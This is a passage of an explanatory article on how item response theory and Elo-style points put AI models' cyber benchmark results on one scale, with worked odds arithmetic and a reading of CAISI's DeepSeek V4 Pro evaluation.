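# Measuring AI cyber capability across several benchmarks on one scale with Elo-style units

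## Task difficulty, model ability and Elo-style points

A cybersecurity benchmark is a fixed set of security problems, or tasks, with an automatic way to check whether an AI model has solved each one. Developers and governments use these benchmarks to judge how much a model could help someone attack or defend a computer system. The result is usually the percentage of tasks the model solved. Some evaluators now also pool results from many benchmarks and publish a score for every model on a single scale. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a scale whose points resemble chess ratings. A 400-point gap on this scale represents a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task.

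That statement about 400 points is exact but easy to misread. It follows from a formula with only two quantities, the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Statisticians developed the formula for human test-takers decades before anyone tested a language model.

### Where percentages fail

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer separate them. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that his company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the last quarter of 2025 the company had written those benchmarks off as "totally saturated". Armadin sells automated attack testing, so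 it has a product to promote, but a government tester has had much the same experience.

That tester is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. No model had finished it before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose success AISI announced in April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The success rate on Zero Energy therefore places both Astra models above GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cannot rank them against each other or distinguish them from a much stronger successor, which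 would also succeed every time.

Saturation can also hide important differences between models. In the spring of 2026, some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because the two had similar scores on many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why these scores were misleading. Some came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April could not score much higher than GPT-5.5. The gap became visible once researchers released ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two harder benchmarks that test whether models can turn known software flaws into working exploits.

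However, older models often have no score on new benchmarks, and evaluators stop running newer models on old ones. Laboratories also choose which parts of a benchmark to run and how to score them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 web-application environments in CVE-Bench. On capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string, OpenAI counts success within twelve attempts, whereas AISI counts single attempts. Even a single evaluator's results can be incomplete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models it uses for comparison.

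Average percentages are a poor way to compare models across benchmarks of different difficulty. If one model solves 80% of an old, easy set of tasks and another solves 40% of a new, hard set, those figures don't show which model is better. Averages can mislead even when both models attempt the same tasks. A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 94% to 99% both add five points, but the second removes five sixths of the remaining failures. And if every current model solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks, those tasks add 50 points to every score without helping to distinguish the models.

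### Ability and difficulty on one axis

Examination boards have long had to compare students who sat different exams, some harder than others. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models developed for this kind of problem. In IRT, the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the models estimate both from the record of right and wrong answers. CAISI explains its own method in these terms, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions.

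IRT starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* shows such a table for eight models on its benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, with the models sorted by strength and the tasks by difficulty. A percentage score averages a model's row and ignores how other models did on each task. IRT uses the columns too, because a task that hardly any model solves is probably hard. It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best reproduce the table. Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale if some models were tested on both.

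Knowing the difficulty of each question helps with shortening tests as well as with ranking. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that roughly ten questions, chosen one after another to suit the model under test, were enough to recover the model's score on several safety benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97–99%. Most questions in a long test are far too easy or far too hard for any given model, so its answers to them add almost no information about its ability.

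CAISI uses the simplest member of the family, the one-parameter logistic model (1PL):

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that a given AI model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula depends only on the difference θ − δ. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. When ability is one unit above difficulty, p is 73%; two units give 88% and three give 95%. One unit below gives 27% (100% minus 73%). The curve never reaches 0 or 1, so the formula always gives the AI model some chance of success and some chance of failure.

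The "one parameter" is the single number attached to each task. A two-parameter model adds the task's discrimination, which is how sharply success rises with ability, and a three-parameter model also adds the chance of getting the answer by luck. Luck matters in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, but much less when a model has to produce a hidden string. CAISI cites simplicity and "strong predictive performance" as its reasons for using one parameter.

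The probability p also has a more concrete meaning for AI models than for pupils, because a pupil remembers a question they have already seen, while a model that keeps no memory between runs can attempt the same task a hundred times. The share of successful attempts is a direct estimate of p. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement models for AI evaluation, emphasizes this point because it lets evaluators check an assumption that psychologists had to accept without testing.

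Under the 1PL, if models attempted the same tasks and every task carries the same weight, the estimate of a model's ability depends only on how many tasks it solved. A model that solved the ten easiest of twenty tasks would get the same θ as one that solved the ten hardest, though the second pattern would be so odd that an evaluator ought to look for a bug. People often describe IRT in a way that could lead a reader to conclude that solving a hard task earns more credit than solving an easy one. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model ranks as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks. Under the 1PL, difficulty affects the comparison when models attempted different tasks, so solving ten out of twenty tasks on a hard set implies a higher θ than solving ten out of twenty on an easy set.

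### The task in the place of the opponent

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the 1PL in 1960, and psychologists still call it the Rasch model. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had proposed nearly the same equation for contests between two competitors. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that competitor i beats competitor j is σ(θᵢ − θⱼ). According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the two models differ only in how the second term is interpreted, as the opponent's strength in Bradley–Terry and as the question's difficulty in Rasch.

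The chess rating system of Arpad Elo is a Bradley–Terry model in different units. If two players have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the expected score of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent therefore has an expected score of 10/11, or 91%. If the opponent is a task and its rating is the task's difficulty, this is the 1PL again. Chess tactics puzzles already have Elo ratings, as Ho and colleagues note in a footnote, and a player who solves one has in effect won a game against it.

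CAISI uses the chess rating unit but calculates ratings differently. A chess federation adjusts a player's rating after each game by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and expected results, so the rating depends partly on the order of the games. CAISI fits all abilities and difficulties at once from the complete table, so the order of the tests has no effect. The label "Elo" can also cause confusion with leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers side by side and the preferred answer counts as a win. Those ratings measure user preference, while CAISI's are based on which tasks each model solves, so the two can't be compared.

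### How 400 points come to mean tenfold odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A chance of 50% is odds of 1, a chance of 90% is odds of 9, and a chance of 10% is odds of one ninth. In the 1PL the odds take a very simple form. The probability of success, written another way, is e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)), and the probability of failure is 1 / (1 + e^(θ − δ)). Dividing the first by the second removes the common denominator:

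p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

The natural logarithm of the odds is then θ − δ. Statisticians call this logarithm the logit, and they also measure θ and δ in units called logits. One more logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.72.

Few people think in multiples of 2.72, so it is convenient to choose a unit that goes with a factor of ten. The odds grow tenfold when θ − δ rises by the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.303. Elo's convention gives that distance the value 400. One logit is then 400 / 2.303 = 173.7 points, and the conversion runs

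points = 173.7 × logits

A gap of d points multiplies the odds by 10^(d/400). A gap of 200 points therefore multiplies them by the square root of 10, or about 3.16, while 100 points multiply them by 1.78 and about 120 points double them. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) wrote that every 200 points equate to a threefold increase in the odds of solving a given task, whereas its July assessment of GLM-5.2 equates 400 points to a tenfold increase. Both describe the same unit, because "threefold" is a rounding of 3.16. An exact factor of three per 200 points would give a ninefold increase over 400 points.

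Converting the starting probability to odds, multiplying the odds, and converting back shows how a gap changes the chance of success on a single task. A model with a 10% chance has odds of 1/9, or 0.111. Ten times that is 1.11, which corresponds to a probability of 1.11 / 2.11, or 53%. The same steps give these rounded figures for other starting points.

| Chance of solving the task | Odds | Chance with 200 more points | Chance with 400 more points |
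|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 26% | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 76% | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 97% | 99% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Multiplying the odds of success by ten multiplies the probability by nearly ten only for tasks that the weaker model almost never solves, as in the first row, where 1% becomes 9%. If the weaker model already solves a task half the time, the probability can at most double, since it can't exceed 100%. For tasks that the weaker model usually solves, it makes more sense to compare failure rates. A model that rises from 90% to 99% has cut its failure rate roughly tenfold. Newspaper phrases such as "ten times better at hacking" would be wrong for most of the table.

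The table also shows why saturated benchmarks are poor at separating models. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks, as Cybench does, and for simplicity that they are all equally difficult. If the weaker of two models can solve half the tasks, its expected score is 20, and a model 400 points stronger should solve about 36. That gap of about 16 tasks is easy to see. If the tasks are so easy that the weaker model solves 90%, the expected scores are 36 and between 39 and 40. The difference in ability is the same, but the scores now differ by only three or four tasks, and luck alone would often change the weaker model's score by two.

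The factor of ten applies to each task separately, not to the percentage score for a whole benchmark. If a model has a 10% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 90% chance on the other half, its expected score is 50%. With 400 more points, those chances rise to 53% and 99%, and the expected score rises to 76%. A reader who started from 50% and used the third row of the table would have predicted 91%. The more a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, the less a given gain in ability changes its total score. For this reason, CAISI's wording in May, the odds "of solving a given task", is the safer of its two versions.

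### Why difficulty drops out of the comparison

So far the 400 points have been extra ability for one model. They can equally be the gap between two models, and here the 1PL has its most useful property. Take models A and B and some task with difficulty δ. The odds for A are e^(θ_A − δ), and the odds for B are e^(θ_B − δ). Divide one by the other:

e^(θ_A − δ) / e^(θ_B − δ) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The difficulty has cancelled. Whatever the task, the ratio between the two models' odds depends only on the gap between their abilities.

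In the table above, the first column can represent model B and the last model A, which is 400 points stronger. On a hard task, B has a 10% chance of success and A has 53%. On a middling task the chances are 50% and 91%, and on an easy one 90% and 99%. A's lead is therefore 43, 41 and 9 percentage points, and its chance is 5.3, 1.8 and 1.1 times B's. Only the ratio of their odds is the same on all three tasks, at 10.

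The rule that 400 points means a tenfold ratio depends entirely on this cancellation. If the ratio changed from task to task, an evaluator would have to say which task it applied to, and no single number could describe the distance between two models. The cancellation also makes it possible to compare models that attempted different tasks, because the gap in ability is supposed to be the same on every task. Psychologists call this property specific objectivity. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, all of this holds only if the 1PL fits the data.

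This is a strong condition, because it implies that if A has better odds than B on one task, A has better odds on every task by the same factor. Models with different specialities violate it. For example, a model that is good with web applications but poor at memory errors in compiled programs will lead a rival on some tasks and trail it on others. Tasks that differ in discrimination also violate it. On a task with twice the usual discrimination, a 400-point gap would mean a hundredfold difference in odds instead of a tenfold one. The 1PL requires a constant ratio, but data from AI models and tasks may or may not show one.

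### A scale without a natural zero

Adding 1,000 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty leaves each difference θ − δ unchanged. The predicted probabilities also stay the same, so no test result could show which version is right. Ho and colleagues point out that the scale in their own model can be shifted in the same way. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero, and they can put it wherever is convenient.

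Published scales are anchored differently. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which studies how AI models lose value, sets the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to zero. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calls its scale arbitrary and fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI needs two fixed points because its formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so neither the zero nor the size of the unit is set in advance. An Epoch point therefore has no constant translation into odds, unlike a CAISI point. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment defines the unit but does not state where the zero lies.

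Only differences between scores on such a scale are therefore meaningful. A model at 1,200 points is not twice as able as a model at 600. If the zero point were moved down by 1,000, the same two models would score 2,200 and 1,600. The ratio would no longer be two, but the gap would still be 600 points and would still mean a factor of 32 in the odds. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Differences between scores on separate scales are not meaningful either. CAISI fitted separate statistical models for its charts of overall and cyber capabilities, so a higher score on the cyber chart than on the overall chart does not show that a system is better at cybersecurity than at other things.

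Epoch AI acknowledges that a value on its index is "an abstract number" by itself, and also provides curves showing the score that a model at each level would get on familiar benchmarks. Scales built from individual tasks can be interpreted similarly, because they place tasks and models on the same axis. A model at 1,000 points solves a 1,000-point task half the time, a model at 1,400 solves it 91% of the time, and a model at 1,800 solves it 99% of the time. A chart that shows models and tasks side by side on this axis is called a Wright map. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends it for checking whether the questions cover the whole range of ability or cluster in one part of it. On a saturated benchmark, nearly all of the tasks are hundreds of points below the leading models.

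## A worked example with three models and two benchmarks

All models, benchmarks and scores in this example are invented. Benchmark A is an older set of 40 tasks, and benchmark B is a newer, harder set of 40. To keep the arithmetic simple, all tasks within each benchmark are equally difficult. Model X is old and attempted only A, where it solved 8 tasks (20%). Model Z is new and attempted only B, where it solved 20 (50%). Model Y came out between the two and attempted both benchmarks, solving 20 of A's tasks (50%) and 4 of B's (10%).

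X and Z have no task in common, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The one-parameter model (1PL) can still estimate the gap between them, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Three models on one line

On benchmark A, model X's odds of solving a task are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and model Y's are 1. Y's odds are 4 times X's, so Y is 400 × log₁₀(4) = 241 points above X. On benchmark B, Y's odds are 1/9 and model Z's are 1. Z's odds are 9 times Y's, so Z is 400 × log₁₀(9) = 382 points above Y.

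Under the 1PL, the gap between two models is the same on every task, so we can add the two gaps to find that Z is 623 points above X. The odds ratios multiply (4 × 9 = 36), so Z's odds of success on any task should be 36 times X's.

The tasks have positions too. A 50% score puts A's tasks level with Y and B's tasks level with Z. With the zero placed, arbitrarily, at Y's ability, the whole example looks like this:

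| Model | Ability in points | Score on A (difficulty 0) | Score on B (difficulty 382) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −241 | 20% | 3% (predicted) |
| Y | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Z | 382 | 90% (predicted) | 50% |

We can predict the two missing scores from the ratings. Z is 382 points above the difficulty of A's tasks, so its odds of solving one are 9 to 1 and its expected score is 90%. X is 623 points below the difficulty of B's tasks, so its odds are 1 to 36 and its expected score is 2.7%.

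CAISI used a similar method in its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and used IRT to estimate the 32% score it reported for the whole benchmark.

Evaluators can test such predictions by hiding results they already have. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes fitting a statistical model to a random 80% of the cells in a table and predicting the rest. It reports that a more flexible relative of the 1PL, which can give each AI model several abilities, typically has an AUC of 92–97%. AUC is the chance that the fitted model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Predicting Z's score on A is harder, though, because Z has no results on A. Truong and Koyejo treat predicting results on benchmarks left entirely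 out of the fit as a separate test.

### Everything hangs on Y

Linking means placing two tests on one scale through shared test-takers or shared questions. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, lists linking among the standard uses of item response models. In the example, only Y has scores on both benchmarks, so the distance between X and Z depends on Y's two scores as much as on X's and Z's scores.

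Suppose that Y had solved 8 of B's tasks instead of 4. Y's odds on B would be 1/4, and Z would be only 241 points above Y. The gap between X and Z would fall from 623 points to 482, and the corresponding odds ratio from 36 to 16. X and Z would have the same scores as before, but B would look easier, so solving half of it would count for less. Z's expected score on A would fall from 90% to 80%, and X's on B would rise from 3% to 6%.

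A ten-point error in Y's score is plausible. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by its developer, Z.ai. If a similar effect changes a linking model's score on one benchmark but not the other, it shifts every comparison that relies on that model.

Low scores also make weak links because a single extra success can change the result a lot. If Y had solved one more task on A, the gap between X and Z would have grown by 17 points. One more on B would have cut it by 44, because going from 4 successes to 5 raises the odds by a much larger proportion than going from 20 to 21. New benchmarks often have this problem, since hardly any model does well on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and their error bars are much wider for those benchmarks.

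A second linking model, W, would provide a check on the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks. If W solves 80% of A and 30% of B, it is 241 points above A's tasks and 147 below B's, which makes B 388 points harder than A. Y's original scores gave 382, so the two estimates nearly agree. But if Y had scored 20% on B, its scores would have given a difference of 241 points, and no single value could match both models. The best fit to all the results would then be about 316 points, with X and Z 557 points apart. The disagreement would also be a sign that luck, a faulty test run or a difference in the models' specialities had affected the results.

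With Y alone there is no such warning. The example has five unknown positions (three models and two benchmarks), but the scale's zero is arbitrary, so one position can be set to any value. The other four can then match any four scores between 0% and 100% exactly. A perfect fit here is therefore no evidence that the 1PL is right.

Without Y as a link, the comparison would be impossible, because one could add 1,000 points to both Z and the tasks of B without changing any predicted score that anyone could check. In *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025) treat the table as a network that joins each test-taker to the questions they attempted, and show that the standard estimate requires this network to be connected. They also prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the table grows, even when the table is so sparse that the share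 of filled cells is close to the minimum that keeps the network connected.

That proof assumes that the gaps fall at random. In AI evaluation they come in blocks, because old models lack scores on new benchmarks and new models lack scores on old ones, so only a few models may connect the benchmarks in a large table. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. They dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer so that the remaining models would link the benchmarks better, and found that changing this cut-off made little difference. A single model can also be poorly connected to the rest. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) estimated Kimi K3's position from one benchmark and gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models.

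### Fitting the whole table

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and people are not very good at judging which tasks are hard for an AI model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested 22 models on three benchmarks and estimated the difficulty of individual questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels, according to NIST's *New Report*. So an evaluator has to estimate a separate δ for each task from the results, along with every model's θ.

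The method starts from the likelihood, which is the probability that the 1PL gives to the results that actually occurred, for some particular choice of abilities and difficulties. For X on benchmark A, where all tasks share one probability p, the likelihood of a given record of 8 successes and 32 failures is

p⁸ × (1 − p)³²

This expression is largest at p = 0.2, the share of tasks that X solved. At p = 0.3 it is 2.8 times smaller, and at p = 0.5 more than 2,000 times smaller. Choosing the values that make the likelihood as large as possible is called maximum likelihood estimation.

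For a whole table, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if model i solved task j and 0 if it failed, and let pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). Multiplying thousands of probabilities gives an absurdly small number, so statisticians add up logarithms instead:

log L = Σ [ xᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + (1 − xᵢⱼ) ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) ]

The sum covers only the pairs in which the model attempted the task, so a missing result doesn't count as a failure. The reason it is missing still matters. Stanford University's *Data*, a textbook chapter, describes a table for the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench with 72 models and 1,055 problems, where 88.8% of the cells have results. Older models attempted earlier versions with 713 or 880 problems. Such gaps don't distort a 1PL fit if the 1PL is true. But if developers left out results because they were poor, the remaining ones would overstate their models' ability.

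At the maximum, each model's expected number of successes equals its actual number, and the same holds for each task. No formula gives all the values at once, because the abilities and difficulties depend on each other. The most direct solution, which Briggs works through in *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, is to alternate between them. The computer first assumes that all tasks are equally hard and finds each test-taker's ability. It shifts the abilities so that their average is zero, holds them fixed, and finds the difficulty of each task. It then finds the abilities again using the new difficulties, and repeats these steps until the values stop changing.

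Briggs runs this on the answers of 1,000 people to five questions from a law school admission test. In the first round, someone who answered one of the five questions correctly gets −1.39 logits, or −241 points. X is the same distance below A's tasks because it also has a success rate of 20%. The largest change in any question's difficulty is 2.39 logits in the first round, 0.10 in the second and about 0.0001 in the fifth, when the program stops. The question that 92% of people answered correctly ends up with a difficulty of −2.48 logits, and the one that 55% answered correctly ends up at +0.62.

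Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data the standard methods were designed for. One obvious difference is that AI benchmarks have few test-takers and many questions instead of the reverse, which matters for joint estimation. Briggs notes that with n questions and many people, this method spreads the difficulties too far apart by a factor of n/(n − 1), which makes them a quarter too wide with five questions and 3% too wide with thirty. Because the 1PL treats models and tasks symmetrically, having few models and a great many tasks stretches the gaps between models instead. The effect would be about 3% with 35 models on every task, but about a quarter with five, so a true gap of 400 points would come out as roughly 500. The worked example avoids the problem because all 40 tasks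 in a benchmark share a single difficulty.

CAISI's two appendices do not specify the estimation method. They do mention that in May CAISI departed from the plain sum above by giving equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain.

### Models that solve everything or nothing

Suppose a model solves all 40 tasks of benchmark A and has attempted nothing else. If its ability is 521 points above the tasks' difficulty, the probability of a perfect record is 14%. At 869 points it is 76%, and at 1,737 points 99.8%. The likelihood keeps rising with ability, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the model's ability is infinity. For a model that solves nothing, the estimate is minus infinity. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* shows the same result for real students on a 31-question mathematics test, where the software returns "Inf" for the two with perfect scores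 and "-Inf" for the one with zero.

A model with a perfect score on one benchmark still has a finite ability estimate if it has failed tasks on another. In CAISI's May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the mathematics benchmark OTIS-AIME-2025 but solved only 71% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, so its overall estimate is finite. The two Astra models that succeeded in every completed run on AISI's Zero Energy range would have no finite estimate on a scale that used only that range.

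An extreme score can also break the link between two benchmarks. If Y had solved none of B's tasks, B could be 500 points above Y's level or 5,000, and the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew. The fit would then place X and Z infinitely far apart, even though both have ordinary scores on their own benchmarks. A linking model is useful only if it solves some tasks and fails others on both benchmarks, or if other models make up for it.

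The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption made before looking at the results about which abilities are plausible. Truong and Koyejo give the standard choice for abilities as a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of one logit, or 174 points. The fitting program subtracts θ²/(2s²) from the log-likelihood for each model, where s is the standard deviation, and does the same for the tasks. This is equivalent to the L2 penalty used in machine learning, which Ho and colleagues include in their fit. The penalty grows as an ability moves away from zero, so the estimate stops where moving further would add more to the penalty than to the log-likelihood.

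The estimate for the model that solved all 40 tasks depends heavily on s, the standard deviation of the prior. If the prior is centred on the tasks' difficulty, the model's estimated ability is 460 points above that difficulty when s is one logit and 649 points above it when s is two. The model's results are the same in both cases, so the 189-point difference comes entirely from the evaluator's assumption about s. Any published figure for a model that has solved every task it attempted has this weakness.

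A prior also pulls ordinary scores toward the middle, an effect called shrinkage. On Briggs's mathematics test, the standard deviation of the students' abilities was 1.16 logits by maximum likelihood (excluding infinite values) and 0.92 with a prior. A strong prior would therefore make the gaps between AI models look smaller than they are. Truong and Koyejo recommend choosing the prior's strength by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts results left out of the fit.

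### Tasks that all models solve, or none

Suppose X, Y and Z also attempt a third benchmark, C, with 40 easy tasks that all three solve. X's average over the benchmarks it attempted rises from 20% to 60%, and Z's rises from 50% to 75%, but the ability gaps don't change. Under maximum likelihood, the difficulty of C's tasks goes to minus infinity, every model's chance of solving them goes to 100%, and they don't affect the other estimates. Tasks that no model solves don't affect them either, because their difficulty goes to plus infinity. This is why *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed all questions on which the tested models' results didn't vary before fitting.

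Tasks that nearly every model solves are only slightly more informative. The information from one attempt about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 99%, so it takes about 25 tasks at 99% to give as much information as one at 50%. A benchmark's size is therefore a poor guide to how precisely it measures a particular model. A task that no current model solves may still be worth keeping, because it could become one of the most informative in the set for a stronger model.

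### Why averages understate the gap

The calculation for X, Y and Z converted whole benchmark scores into odds, which was valid only because the tasks within each benchmark were equally hard. When difficulties vary, the same gain in ability raises the average score less, as in the earlier case where 400 points lifted a score from 50% only to 76%. Odds computed from averages therefore understate the gap between two models.

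Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are 3 logits (521 points) below model P's ability and the other half are 3 logits above it. P solves 95% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, so it scores 50%. A model 400 points stronger has ten times P's odds on every task. It solves 99.5% of the easy tasks and 33% of the hard ones, so it scores 66%. These scores correspond to odds of 1 for P and about 2 for the stronger model, so someone who had only the scores would conclude that the stronger model was 118 points ahead.

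In each row below, the weaker model scores 50% and the stronger one is 400 points above it.

| Difficulty relative to the weaker model | Stronger model's score | Odds ratio of the averages | Gap the averages imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks level with it | 91% | 10 | 400 points |
| Half 382 points below, half 382 above | 76% | 3.1 | 198 points |
| Half 521 points below, half 521 above | 66% | 2.0 | 118 points |

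The stronger model has little room to improve on the easy tasks, and it still fails the hard ones most of the time, even with ten times the weaker model's odds of success.

This can more than double the estimated gap between X and Z. Suppose that A and B each had the mix in the last row, with half the tasks 521 points below the benchmark's midpoint and half 521 above. The same four scores of 20%, 50%, 10% and 50% would then put X 593 points below Y and Z 763 points above it. X and Z would be about 1,355 points apart, compared with the 623 calculated at the start.

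An evaluator with the result of every task can avoid this error, because the fit estimates each task's difficulty separately. An evaluator with only the published averages has to correct for it. Ho and colleagues, who work from averages, give each benchmark a slope that reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty: score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the slope. If α is 1 for a benchmark of equally hard tasks, it is about 0.18 at the midpoint of the 521-point mix, so a small gain in ability moves the log-odds of the average by less than a fifth as much. The correction is approximate, because no single slope fits that mix across its whole range. Over the 400-point gain in the table, the effective slope is closer to 0.3.

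## DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026: cyber as one of five domains

CAISI's 2025 reports had no overall score. In September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and gave the gaps as percentages. The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI published a table of results on eight benchmarks for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

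A reader of that table has to weigh the benchmarks against each other, and the two cyber benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench, often give different results. Kimi K2 Thinking led OpenAI's gpt-oss by 8 points on CVE-Bench and trailed it by nearly 10 on Cybench. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 were about a point apart on CVE-Bench and 27 points apart on Cybench. CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement in cyber over the older DeepSeek V3.1. That is a fair summary of a 14-point gain on CVE-Bench and no gain on Cybench, but someone who trusted CVE-Bench more could have concluded that the improvement was larger.

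When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, it used a statistical fit to do this weighing. The weights are implicit in the fit, so they are harder to see.

### The scores and the ratings

V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. CAISI ran it on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. It then reported results on nine benchmarks in five domains. Only one of the nine, CTF-Archive-Diamond, measured cyber capability.

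| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
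| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no score |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| **All five** | **Elo-style points** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** | **749 ± 46** |

The ratings in the last row come from a larger fit of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI did not name the other seven benchmarks in May. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 lists six older benchmarks that it still uses in its fits, including Cybench and CVE-Bench, and these were probably in the May fit too. Older benchmarks like these let the fit compare V4 Pro with models released before CAISI adopted its newer tests.

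CAISI's headline finding is that V4 Pro lags the frontier by about eight months. It bases this on V4 Pro performing similarly to one of those models, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5 does not appear in the table of scores, so the comparison depends on the fit and on the models and tasks that link the results used in it.

The plus-or-minus figures are 95% confidence intervals. They separate V4 Pro from Opus 4.6, which is 199 points higher, but not from GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are 51 points apart, with a margin of error of 54 points if the errors are independent. CAISI needed a US model of similar ability for a cost comparison, so it used GPT-5.4 mini and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks.

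### Fourteen to one overall, five to one in cyber

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro. Every 400 points is a tenfold change in odds, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). Combining the intervals on the two scores gives a range of roughly 11 to 18 times.

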